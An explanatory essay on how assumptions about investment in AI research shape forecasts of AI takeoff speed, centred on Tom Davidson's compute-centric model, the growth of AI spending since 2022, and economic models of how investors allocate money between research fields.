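# How Incentives to Invest in AI Research Affect Forecasts of AI Takeoff Speed

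## Takeoff speed and the part that investment plays in it

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from having a large effect on the economy to being able to do nearly all cognitive work, meaning the parts of any job that are done by the brain or could be done remotely. How long this period lasts depends on technical matters, such as how much harder it is to build a fully capable system than a partly capable one, and on how much money, computing power and skilled labour people put into AI research during it. A short takeoff would leave governments and companies little time to react. It would also leave less time for AI progress to spread around the world, as Tom Davidson points out in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), and so raise the chance that one company or country gains a decisive lead.

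Forecasters have no agreed measure of takeoff. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used world output, and called takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson, working for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff length as the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them. His simulations gave a median of about three years, with a wide spread on either side.

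Davidson's definition weights each task by its economic value in 2020, measured by what people earned doing it. If 1% of all pay went to people for keeping accounts, that work makes up 1% of tasks. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so would be profitable and organisations that made it a priority could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in place of everybody who does the task. Davidson concedes that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. He thought 5% too low, since a few isolated successes such as automated driving could account for it, and 50% too high, since by then AI might already have transformed the economy. At 20% the sums are large. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and roughly half of it went to workers, so a fifth of their work was worth some $10 trillion a year.

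This measure concerns what AI could do, whether or not firms use it that way. Davidson therefore separates "capabilities takeoff" from "impact takeoff", and trusts his forecasts of capabilities more because regulation and slow adoption make the economic effects harder to predict. Investment partly links the two, since a company earns revenue only from AI that customers use. Slow adoption can therefore reduce the money available for further research, unless investors are willing to pay in advance for what the technology might earn later.

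### Effective compute and the growth identity

To estimate how many years AI will take to gain new capabilities, Davidson needs a quantity that grows over time and determines which tasks AI can do. He uses effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software that runs on it. Researchers measure computing power in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. If better algorithms let a developer train the same system with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold without any new chips. Epoch AI, a research institute, cites studies in *GATE* (2025) which found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months.

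Davidson then assumes that some amount of effective compute is enough to train AI for 20% of cognitive tasks, and that some larger amount is enough for all of them. His best guess is that the second amount is four orders of magnitude (10,000 times) larger than the first, though he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. This simplifies a lot, because it combines every kind of algorithmic progress into a single number and leaves out data, which may run short or be expensive to collect. Epoch AI makes the same simplification in *GATE* and lists it among that model's limitations. The advantage is that the length of takeoff can be calculated by dividing the gap between the two amounts by the speed at which effective compute grows, and that speed has only three parts.

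The effective compute in the largest training run (the computation that produces the most capable AI system of its day) is a product:

effective compute = software efficiency × computing per dollar × dollars spent

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Writing g for a growth rate, this gives the growth identity:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(computing per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

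In a worked example in the *Takeoff speeds report*, software efficiency grows at 40% a year, computing per dollar at 40% and dollars spent at 30%, for a total of 110%. These rates are continuously compounded, so effective compute triples every year and grows a millionfold in about 13 years. At the same rate, Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude would take a little over eight years to cross.

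If spending on training runs stopped growing and nothing else changed, the total would fall to 80% and crossing the same gap would take 11.5 years. This calculation understates the effect of investment, because the other two terms also depend on money. Software becomes more efficient when companies pay researchers to find better algorithms and pay for the computing to test them. Computing per dollar rises when chip firms pay to design better chips. If research budgets also stalled, and the two rates of 40% fell to 20% each, crossing the gap would take 23 years.

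### Why speed and arrival date can move apart

The length of a takeoff is separate from the date when full automation arrives. A three-year takeoff could begin in 2030 or in 2060, and a change that shortens takeoff does not always bring full automation sooner.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post for general readers, Davidson holds fixed the difficulty of building AI that can do everything and varies the difficulty of building AI that can do 20% of tasks. If the partly capable system is almost as hard to build as the fully capable one, takeoff is short, but the world waits longer for useful AI and gets less help from it with the remaining research. In his model, shortening takeoff by two years this way delays full automation by three years. The trade-off holds when this gap in difficulty is the only thing that changes. A steady increase in spending over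 the whole period would both shorten takeoff and bring full automation forward.

The timing of investment can separate the two just as easily. In the table below, AI that can automate 20% of tasks requires three more orders of magnitude of effective compute, and full automation requires another four. The growth rates are invented for illustration.

| Pattern of investment | Growth before 20% (orders of magnitude a year) | Years until 20% | Growth after 20% (orders of magnitude a year) | Takeoff length (years) | Years until 100% |
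|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 8 | 14 |
| Early surge | 1.0 | 3 | 0.4 | 10 | 13 |
| Late surge | 0.25 | 12 | 1.0 | 4 | 16 |

Full automation arrives a year sooner with an early surge in investment than with steady investment, but takeoff lasts two years longer. With a late surge, full automation arrives two years later and takeoff is half as long.

A company can quickly enlarge a training run by giving it a larger share of existing chips, but only until the run uses all of them. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson estimated that this left room for three to four orders of magnitude of growth, and expected that room to shrink to one or two by 2030. Whatever part of it companies use up before takeoff starts can't speed takeoff up. A forecaster who gets total investment right but its timing wrong can therefore misjudge both when takeoff starts and how fast it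 goes. If companies invest earlier than forecast, for example, takeoff could start sooner but go more slowly than predicted.

### How research spending becomes progress

Two of the three terms in the growth identity depend on research, so a takeoff model needs a rule for how much progress a given amount of research produces. The earlier forecasting framework on which Davidson built, Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors, had no such rule. Cotra let algorithms and hardware improve at steady exponential rates. That is reasonable as long as research effort keeps growing as it did in the past, and it will be wrong if effort starts to grow much faster or slower. Davidson and Epoch AI both use a semi-endogenous growth model instead, in which research effort produces technical progress but each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In one line:

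progress per year = constant × effort^λ × level^φ

"Level" is the current state of the technology, for example software efficiency, and "progress" is the amount by which it rises in a year. "Effort" is the research input: researchers, equipment and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research themselves. Epoch AI's *GATE* measures effort by the money spent. The constant sets the overall productivity of research. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress increases when more effort is applied at the same time. It is normally below one because people duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others, so ten researchers achieve more in ten years than a hundred do in one. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects new progress. It is below one in a semi-endogenous model, so constant effort produces ever smaller percentage gains.

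If the constant is 0.05, λ is one half and φ is zero, so that past progress neither helps nor hinders, a hundred researchers add 0.05 × √100 = 0.5 units a year. Starting from a level of 1, they take two years to reach 2, four more to reach 4 and another eight to reach 8. To keep doubling the level every two years, their employer would need 400 researchers for the second doubling and 1,600 for the third.

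In this example, each doubling of the technology takes two doublings of effort. In general, one doubling of effort produces λ/(1 − φ) doublings of technology in the long run, and estimates of this ratio differ greatly between fields. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, cite an estimate of about 0.32 for productivity in the whole United States economy, which means research effort must grow almost ninefold for productivity to double. (They and Epoch AI write the equation for percentage growth, so their φ equals one minus the φ used here.) Davidson's estimates for AI are much higher. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research has produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, and that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. He calls the spending data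 behind the software figure shaky.

If a company doubles its research budget once and then holds it there, efficiency grows faster for a while, but its growth rate then falls again. Research effort has to keep growing to sustain growth in efficiency, so a forecaster needs a projection of spending over time, not just its current level.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge that the equation fits economic history relatively well, including the way output growth has tracked population growth. But they also say that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to find, and that explanations centred on institutions deserve some weight. Another reason for caution is that applying the equation to AI means extending it to rates of spending growth well outside the historical record. However, the alternative of extending past trends also relies on an assumption about research effort, though a less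 visible one.

### Assumed investment and chosen investment

A forecaster can either assume a path of spending or derive it from the incentives to invest. Suppose that somebody wants to forecast how much bread a town's bakery will produce in ten years. They could assume that the baker buys a new oven every two years, even if the price of flour doubles or a rival opens across the street. Investment is then exogenous, which means that the modeller fixes it in advance, by a growth rate or a rule that no actor in the model chooses. Alternatively, the forecaster could work out how many ovens are worth buying, given the prices of an oven and a loaf and what the baker would earn by putting the money elsewhere. Investment is then endogenous, which means that actors inside the model choose it based on costs and expected returns.

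The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes Davidson's simulation as an endogenous growth model. The term fits technology, since research inside the model produces the progress in software and hardware, but it does not fit the decision to pay for that research. Spending on AI grows with output in the simulation, but nobody in the model compares AI research with other uses for the money. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson acknowledges that the model does not represent actors' incentives and that it makes "hacky assumptions" about how investment changes once the world "wakes up" to AI's potential. Investment is endogenous in *GATE*, but it is chosen by a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who allocates the whole economy's resources for the benefit of its households.

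Outside the models, many people make these decisions, and each of them has alternatives. An investor can put money into AI research, a power station or government bonds. A company can use a chip to train its next system or to serve customers of its current one, and an engineer can design AI chips or work for a bank. The potential gain from AI research looks large compared with the spending on it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson compares the $10 trillion a year that 20% automation could add with yearly research spending of about $100 billion on hardware and $20 billion on AI software. But the $10 trillion would go to the world as a whole, and the firm that pays for the research may receive only a small part of it.

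A forecast of takeoff speed that ignores how people decide whether to put money, chips and researchers into AI research could err in either direction. If firms expect to keep little of the value they create, they may spend less than a modeller has assumed, and takeoff may take longer. If they fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first, they may spend more than the returns alone would justify. The decision also depends on the forecast itself, because an investor who expects full automation within three years has reason to spend differently today from one who expects it in thirty.

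## How takeoff models set investment without modelling incentives

The Full Takeoff Model, the simulation behind Davidson's estimate of a three-year takeoff, runs in short time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and the share of cognitive tasks AI can automate with it. It then updates software efficiency, computing per dollar and spending on training for the next step. Investment enters the model as a short list of growth rates. Davidson chose one set for the years before "wake-up", his term for the moment when governments, technology companies and armed forces notice how valuable AI could be, and another for the years after.

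### The investment rule

Before wake-up, investment continues much as it did when Davidson wrote. Spending on hardware research grows at about 4% a year and on software research at about 20%. Davidson started from an estimate that Google's language model PaLM cost about $10 million to train in 2022, and guessed that the most expensive training run would cost about $4 billion by 2030, which means growth of 75% a year. If wake-up has not happened by then, training runs grow only as fast as the world's supply of computing power.

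In the main text of his summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson sets wake-up at the point when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, though a footnote gives 3%. He values 1% of the world's cognitive work at about $500 billion a year, so AI at the 6% mark could do work worth roughly $3 trillion a year. Takeoff starts later, at 20%, so the faster growth rates that follow wake-up apply throughout takeoff.

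| Quantity | Growth a year before wake-up | Growth a year after wake-up | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on AI computing | about 20% until 2030 | 22% | 10% of world output |
| Share of the world's computing power in the largest run | about 55% until 2030, then none | 72% | 10% of the world's computing power |
| Hardware research spending | 4% | 17% | 1% of world output |
| Software research spending | 20% | 25% | a set share of world output |

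The first two figures for the years before wake-up follow from rough estimates in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*. He supposed that spending on AI computing would grow about fivefold between 2022 and 2030, and that the cost of the largest training run would grow about 400-fold. Multiplied together, the first two ceilings limit the largest run to 1% of world output, or about $1 trillion when he wrote. In his simulations, AI can usually do all cognitive tasks before spending gets that high.

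Davidson gives different figures for how fast the chip share grows. In the full report, it grows at 110% a year in one place and 75% in another. The table uses the published summary, which describes the growth both as roughly threefold a year and as a rate of 72%. With continuous compounding, a 72% rate only doubles the share each year, and tripling it would take 110%. The ceiling on hardware research also varies, from 1% of world output in the summary to 3% in the full report.

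Wake-up causes large changes in two of the four quantities, the growth rate of hardware research, which quadruples, and the share of chips that companies give to a single run. Worldwide spending on AI computing barely speeds up, and the growth rate of software research rises from 20% to 25%.

### Where the growth rates came from

Davidson chose the 22% for AI computing by asking how fast chip production could grow if the world tried as hard as it could, because he expected supply to be the limit by then. He used four comparisons. Semiconductor industry revenue had grown 6% to 18% a year, depending on the period. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and many others, had grown 14% to 29% a year. Countries fighting in the Second World War mostly raised their munitions output by 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories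 doubled in that time, output would grow 14% to 35% a year.

He gave the industry's revenue the least weight, since demand had held it back. He narrowed the other three ranges according to how relevant they seemed, lowering the top of the munitions range to 30% because chips have a much more complicated supply chain. The midpoints of the narrowed ranges were 22.5%, 25% and 17.5%, which average about 22%. Anything below 10% or above 40% would have surprised him.

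For hardware research, Davidson looked at periods of deliberate effort to expand a field. American spending on defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research at 36% from a small base. He also looked at chip companies with fast-growing sales. Nvidia had raised its research budget by 19% a year and ASML, which builds the machines that print chips, by 17%, but TSMC by only 4% to 5%. Davidson settled on growth of 17% a year. For software research he chose 25%, because the field was smaller and already seemed to be growing at 20% or more, judging by the number of people publishing papers in it.

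Davidson describes these numbers as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Each historical comparison behind them also reflects what particular buyers were willing to pay for. Governments at war wanted shells almost regardless of price, and the American space programme did not have to earn a profit. Even with better data, an average of such cases can't be adjusted if AI turns out to be more or less profitable than expected, because profit is not one of its inputs.

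At one point in the report, Davidson reasons as an investor would. He writes that if a company is going to spend $1 trillion on computing for a training run, it is worth spending $500 billion on research that doubles computing per dollar. By that logic, spending on hardware research should jump once training runs become very large. But in the simulation, this spending starts at about $80 billion in 2022 and can never grow faster than its assumed rate, apart from a small boost when the economy speeds up.

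This matters because hardware progress depends on all the money spent so far. If annual spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to start growing faster than 10% a year. A sudden doubling of research budgets would shorten that delay, and Davidson worried that he had been too cautious in leaving out such a jump. He also doubted whether the field could use that much extra money well.

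### The baseline sum

Davidson first estimated takeoff length from human investment alone, as though companies built ever better AI and used it only for demonstrations. Of the four orders of magnitude in the gap, he assumed that one would come from giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. The other three have to come from better software, better chips and more chips, which together add about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year:

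(4 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.5, or about 8 years

The chip share contributes one order of magnitude to this sum whether it doubles or triples each year, as long as it reaches its ceiling within the eight years. The discrepancy between Davidson's figures therefore doesn't affect the result. The growth rate has a modest effect when the gap is small. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take 2.9 years to cross if the share doubled every year and 2.5 years if it tripled.

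How far the share can still rise when takeoff begins matters more. If companies had already pushed the share to its ceiling, all four orders of magnitude would have to come from the slower sources, and takeoff would last ten years. An early wake-up could easily cause this, because a share that triples every year uses up one order of magnitude in about two years.

The date of wake-up depends in turn on the assumed gap between the requirements for 20% and 100% automation, which has nothing to do with investors. A critic who went through the model's code found that Davidson had tied the requirements for the easiest tasks to the size of this gap. If a user widens the gap from four to seven orders of magnitude by making full automation harder, and leaves the requirement for 20% unchanged, AI reaches 6% about two and a half years sooner, so investment speeds up earlier.

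Davidson's full simulation includes delays and bottlenecks that the simple sum ignores. With his best guesses as inputs, human investment alone gave a takeoff of about 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the research and the economy shortened this to about five years. The median of about three years came from thousands of runs with different inputs. Many of these runs used a smaller gap or made research easier for AI to automate than other work.

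### How output growth raises spending

Part of investment does respond to events inside the model, because Davidson sets spending on the largest training run as a fraction of world output. Without AI, output grows at about 3% a year. If automation raises that to 7%, spending on training grows four percentage points faster. In the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the same loop covers the whole economy, so output in one step determines how much capital and computing power the economy has in the next. The modeller sets the paths of workforce size and general productivity from outside the model.

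Spending on AI is therefore partly endogenous, but only because it is set as a share of output. Extra output leads to more spending on training even if the last training run earned nothing.

The loop is also weak at first. Davidson estimates that automation has little effect on the growth of spending on computing, compared with the assumed rise in human investment, until AI has taken over about 45% of cognitive tasks. The threshold is about 25% for software efficiency and computing per dollar. These estimates leave out bottlenecks, which would raise both percentages somewhat. For roughly the first third of takeoff, measured in tasks, spending on computing depends on little besides the growth rates he chose.

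### The missing profit motive

In an online discussion of his report, Davidson called the model's lack of profit incentives a significant weakness. He suggested, for example, that even after wake-up, AI firms might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion. Takeoff would then be slower.

A limit of $5 billion is 1/200 of his ceiling of about $1 trillion. If spending on the largest run stopped growing at that level, better software and chips would together add about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, at the rates in his baseline sum. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would then take about 13 years instead of eight. Even this assumes research budgets keep growing, but firms that could not finance a larger run would probably cut those too.

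The error could also go the other way. Davidson's strongest case for a fast takeoff includes the possibility that investment rises ten- or a hundredfold very quickly, because AI spending starts from such a low level and the economic and military rewards would be huge. His strongest case for a slow takeoff includes a slow rise in human investment. The model's growth rates lie between the two, but neither case includes an account of what would make investors behave that way.

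Better investment assumptions might not change the forecast much. Davidson tested each input by moving it from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, then listed the seven that mattered most for takeoff speed. The computing power needed to train fully capable AI ranked first, the size of the gap ranked second, and none of the seven was an investment growth rate.

That result is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson expects the growth rates to move together, and he gave them a strong correlation in his repeated simulations, so changing one at a time understates their joint effect. The test also varied only the speed of growth. It could not cover a year in which investors withdrew their money or tripled their investment, because the rule does not allow for either. Investment incentives could still matter less than technical difficulty, but this test does not settle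 the question.

### Investment in other forecasts

Cotra's Bio Anchors has an even simpler rule. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two and a half years until it reaches 1% of US GDP, a little over $200 billion, and then grows at 3% a year. The rule includes no wake-up, and progress in AI does not affect spending. Combined with Cotra's steady trends for hardware and software, the faster rate of spending growth would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in 11 years, and the slower rate in 15.

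Davidson's best-guess forecast puts full automation about six years earlier than Bio Anchors would put a somewhat less capable kind of AI. He estimates that faster growth in the share of world output spent on the largest training run brings the date forward by about two years, and that AI's help with research and economic growth brings it forward by about six, while other changes in his model push it back. Changing the assumed spending path therefore moved his forecast less than adding automation did. But both spending paths rise smoothly, and the arrival dates are weak evidence about how long takeoff lasts.

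The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, enters its own projections of available computing power and researchers directly into its current model instead of using a spending rule. This avoids guessing how dollars turn into chips and staff. However, those projections stay the same whether AI companies in the model are doing well or badly, so investment is as exogenous as it is in Bio Anchors.

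### The spending record since 2022

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report complained that nobody had tested the model against real events. The reviewer suggested starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade, and identifying the earliest predictions that could prove wrong. Investment growth is one of the few parts of the model that observers can check before takeoff. When the report came out in January 2023, the rush of investors that Davidson expected had not yet happened, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

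Spending has since risen sharply. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms had $380 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips inside them. Forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. Most of the increase came after 2023, since four of the largest spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, together spent about $150 billion in both 2022 and 2023.

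Sales of AI chips grew even faster. Davidson had estimated the whole market at about $20 billion a year, with Nvidia holding about 80% of it. Nvidia's reported data-centre revenue rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $190 billion in the year to January 2026.

| Measure | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Worldwide spending on AI computing, Davidson's rate after wake-up | 22% |
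| Capital expenditure of the largest technology firms, 2022 to 2025 | about 30% |
| The same, 2025 to 2026 (forecast) | about 70% |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue, three years to January 2026 | about 85% |

Training runs also became expensive sooner than Davidson assumed. He had the cost of the largest run growing from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, reaching $100 million in about 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon afterwards that training it had cost more than $100 million. This comparison is less reliable than the ones based on company accounts, because companies seldom publish training costs and can count them in different ways.

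Davidson's 22% rate refers to real quantities, so we can't conclude that it is too low by a factor of three or four. He uses spending on computing as a proxy for the number of chips, and deliberately leaves out any rise in the price of a given chip when demand is high. If a chip company sells twice as many chips as last year and charges 50% more for each, its revenue triples, but the quantity in Davidson's terms only doubles. If the new chips are also faster, that improvement belongs under computing per dollar, and counting it again as investment would exaggerate progress.

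Sales of AI chips can also grow without much growth in total chip production, because a manufacturer can switch an existing factory from phone chips to AI chips. Davidson knew that the AI chip market was already growing at about 30% a year, but he set this figure aside for that reason. Switching can sustain rapid growth for several years, until few other chips are left to displace. The capital expenditure figures are an even less precise measure of AI research spending, since they include buildings, warehouses and computers that serve customers.

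Even with generous allowances for prices and switching, the recent growth is hard to reconcile with the slow rates that Davidson assumed for the years before wake-up. This counts against his assumption only if AI had not yet reached the 6% trigger. In 2023 he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year. By that method, the trigger would correspond to about $3 trillion a year. AI companies' revenue is still a small fraction of that, so by this measure spending accelerated well before the trigger.

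Revenue is an imperfect guide, though, because the trigger depends on what AI could readily automate, and many organisations have not tried to use it. Someone who believes current AI could take over 6% of cognitive work could argue that the timing of wake-up roughly matched the model. Nobody measures this percentage directly, so the argument can't be settled with data. But spending was already rising by 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, so it is more likely that investors moved earlier than in the model.

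Early investment fits Davidson's description of wake-up better than the number he chose does. He expected impressive demonstrations to convince people long before AI produced trillions of dollars of value. Investors who react to demonstrations are betting on what AI will do later, so a trigger based on what AI can do now is a poor substitute for their expectations. Early investment also leaves less room to scale up training runs once takeoff begins.

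Wachter and Wachter argue that the big technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. They build an economic model with rare booms in productivity and choose the size of the boom that would justify the increase in investment projected through 2027. They therefore treat spending as evidence of what investors expect, rather than assuming how investment responds to AI. If those expectations are disappointed, investment could fall while AI is still improving. In the Full Takeoff Model, poor returns can never cause a fall, because Davidson assigned investment positive growth rates both before and after wake-up.

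## How an investor weighs AI research against other uses of money

An investor judges AI research by comparing its return with what the same money could earn elsewhere. Suppose a fund manager expects another dollar spent on AI research to return $1.30 and another dollar spent on drug trials to return $1.15. She moves money from trials to AI. As she does, AI companies use up their best ideas and the return on further AI research falls. The return on drug trials rises, because she now pays only for the most promising ones. She stops when the last dollar returns the same in both, after allowing for risk and delay.

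This equal-returns condition applies to the last dollar invested, which can earn far less than the average dollar. Davidson compares totals, a possible $10 trillion a year against about $120 billion of research spending. The comparison suggests that AI research as a whole is a bargain for the world, but an investor can't use it to work out what the next billion dollars would add.

### Splitting a budget between two kinds of research

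Suppose that research spending R in some sector returns this much to the investor:

return = κ × B × R^ε

Here κ (kappa) is the capture share, the fraction of the research's value that goes to whoever paid for it, and B is the size of the opportunity. The exponent ε (epsilon) lies between zero and one and describes how quickly good ideas run out. If ε is one half, an investor has to spend four times as much to double the return.

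One more dollar of spending adds εκB ÷ R^(1−ε), which shrinks as R grows. An investor who divides a fixed budget between two sectors makes this amount equal in both. If ε is the same in each, it cancels from the front:

κ₁B₁ ÷ R₁^(1−ε) = κ₂B₂ ÷ R₂^(1−ε)

Rearranging gives the split:

R₁/R₂ = (κ₁B₁/κ₂B₂)^(1/(1−ε))

If the fund manager has $100 billion, ε is one half, and AI and medicine offer equal payoffs, she gives $50 billion to each. If the payoff κB is instead three times as large for AI as for medicine, she gives AI nine times as much, or $90 billion against $10 billion. The ninefold figure is illustrative and depends heavily on ε.

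| ε | AI spending for each dollar spent on medicine, if the AI payoff is three times as large | AI's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $4.30 | 81% |
| 0.5 | $9 | 90% |
| 0.75 | $81 | 99% |

AI research needs only a moderate advantage to attract almost all the money when returns diminish slowly, but even a large advantage leaves much of the money for other uses when returns diminish quickly. Because κ and B multiply each other, a company that expects to keep a tenth of a $10 trillion opportunity has the same incentive to invest as one that expects to keep all of a $1 trillion opportunity.

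The example also assumes that the budget can't grow. If the manager can borrow as much as she likes at a fixed interest rate, she adds money to each sector until the return on the last dollar just covers the interest on it. After the AI payoff triples, she raises AI spending from $50 billion to $450 billion and leaves medicine at $50 billion. The ratio is again nine to one, but AI spending has grown ninefold, compared with an increase from $50 billion to $90 billion under the fixed budget. A takeoff forecast depends on this growth, so a forecaster needs to know whether AI spending comes from a fixed budget or from borrowing, as well as how attractive AI looks. Real capital markets fall between the two cases, since heavy borrowing tends to push up interest rates.

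### Why expected capability raises spending today

Most of the payoff from AI research is in the future, so investors convert it to a present value, the amount of money they would accept today in its place. A payoff of X in T years is worth X ÷ (1 + r)^T now, where r is the discount rate, the yearly return an investor could get elsewhere at similar risk. At a 10% discount rate, $100 billion is worth about $39 billion today if it arrives in ten years and about $62 billion if it arrives in five.

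An investor who starts to expect the payoff five years sooner therefore values it 61% more highly, even though AI has not improved. If ε is one half and she can borrow at a fixed rate, she would spend about 2.6 times as much. At a discount rate of 20%, the same change in forecast would raise her spending about sixfold, though from a much lower level. Risk reduces spending in the same way as delay. If she thinks the project has a 50% chance of success, she halves the expected payoff and spends a quarter as much.

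Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, adds up a whole stream of profits in this way in his lecture course. The value of an innovation, as Acemoglu (2024), in *14.452 Economic Growth*, defines it, is the sum of all its future profits, each discounted back to the present. An equivalent form is easier to apply to AI:

r × value = profit this year + rise in value this year

An investment with no profit this year can still be worth holding, as long as its value rises at the rate r. If investors stop expecting the value to rise and there are still no profits, their expected return is zero and they should put their money elsewhere, even if the technology is still improving.

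Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, has committed to spending more than its current revenue could support. It published the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing in October 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), its five largest computing contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year on average once suppliers deliver the equipment. That is more than twice its second-quarter revenue rate of about $46 billion a year. The total commitment is less certain. Tom's Hardware calculates roughly $800 billion, while Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives $518 billion.

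In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. A company selling shares has an incentive to describe its prospects favorably, so its contracts are better evidence of what it expects than its stated plan.

Expecting rapid progress can also give investors a reason to wait. If better chips will halve the cost of a research project next year, an investor who waits gives up a year of profit but saves half the cost. Progress also makes the resulting product obsolete sooner. At a discount rate of 10%, a product that earned the same profit every year forever would be worth ten years' profit, while one that a rival replaced after a year would be worth slightly less than one year's profit. Expected capability therefore raises spending most when investing early brings a lasting advantage, such as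 experience or loyal customers.

### Large markets and scarce goods

The size of the opportunity, B, so far taken as given, depends on what the economy already produces, and therefore on earlier research. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) explains this dependence through two forces that determine which technologies companies develop. The market-size effect draws research to technologies that many people can use. The price effect draws it to technologies for producing scarce goods, because those sell at high prices.

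Acemoglu's lecture derives both effects from a model with two groups of workers, skilled and unskilled. Each group makes its own kind of good, using machines designed for that group. Companies invent the machines, hold permanent patents on them and sell them at a profit. If V is the value of a new machine, p the price of the goods it helps to make, and H and L the numbers of skilled and unskilled workers, then in the long run:

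V_H/V_L = (p_H/p_L)^(1/β) × H/L

The final ratio is the market-size effect, and the price ratio is the price effect. The constant β lies between zero and one and is larger when workers contribute more to production relative to machines. The two effects work in opposite directions. Adding skilled workers enlarges the market for their machines but also makes their goods more plentiful and therefore cheaper.

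Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one kind of worker can replace the other. If the skilled workforce doubles and technology has not yet adjusted, the relative value of a new machine for skilled workers changes by a factor of 2^((σ−1)/σ). When σ is 2, this value rises by 41%. When σ is one half, it falls by half, because the economy has too few unskilled workers to work with the skilled ones.

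The companies in Acemoglu's model also follow an equal-returns condition. They invest in both kinds of machine only if a dollar of research creates the same value in each. Otherwise, they put all the money into the more profitable kind until the values are equal again. They do this because Acemoglu assumes that a dollar of research always produces the same number of inventions. If returns diminished, as they do for the fund manager, the companies would shift money gradually.

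Research seems to respond to profit in practice. In his slides *Directed Technological Change*, Acemoglu (2016) cites studies which found that drug companies develop more medicines for larger groups of patients, that policies which make vaccines more profitable lead to more vaccine research, and that higher energy prices lead to more energy-saving inventions. These studies support the direction of the effect, but they don't show how strongly AI research would respond, and the payoffs were far smaller than those AI investors expect.

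### What happens when people are the bottleneck

In a takeoff, the two groups become AI systems and people. Acemoglu reports that most estimates of σ for skilled and unskilled workers lie between 1.4 and 2, which favours the market-size effect. Models of AI often assume that σ is below one for individual tasks. Korinek and Suh (2024) make this assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* because they divide work into very small steps, and a job usually needs all of its steps. If software writes code ten times faster but a person still has to decide what the program should do, that decision soon limits how quickly the program can be finished.

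A small calculation shows how this affects investment. Suppose that output depends equally on work done by AI and work done by people, that σ is one half, and that each amount starts at 1:

output = 2 ÷ (1/AI work + 1/human work)

Output starts at 1. If AI work rises tenfold, output rises only to 1.82, and it can never exceed 2 without more human work.

| Change | Gain in output when AI work is 1 | Gain in output when AI work is 10 |
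|---|---|---|
| Twice as much AI work | 33% | 5% |
| Twice as much human work | 33% | 83% |

Cheap AI output has reduced the gain from producing more of it and raised the gain from easing the human bottleneck. An investor who was originally indifferent between the two would now put most of her research money into easing the bottleneck.

Economists call this drag on growth the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that activities that are hard to improve take up a growing share of costs. Erdil and Besiroglu recount a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which this effect can limit growth even when automation is nearly complete. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) lists more recent models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which hard-to-improve steps also limit research. It also describes a 2026 model in which runaway growth is possible despite these bottlenecks if automation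 spreads to further tasks fast enough.

How fast automation advances depends partly on investors, who may respond to bottlenecks by funding research to overcome them. That research can be AI research, if its purpose is to let AI do the tasks that people still do. Companies would then spend less on making existing AI cheaper and more on widening what it can do. This shift would shorten takeoff, as Davidson measures it, even while the bottlenecks held back the economy.

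*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) includes a formal definition that supports this argument. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the supply of that task or the value of one more unit of it also grows without limit. If supply stays fixed while the rest of the economy keeps growing, the reward for automating the task eventually exceeds any finite cost. The argument fails for tasks that no amount of computing would automate, and it doesn't determine how long the reward takes to become large enough.

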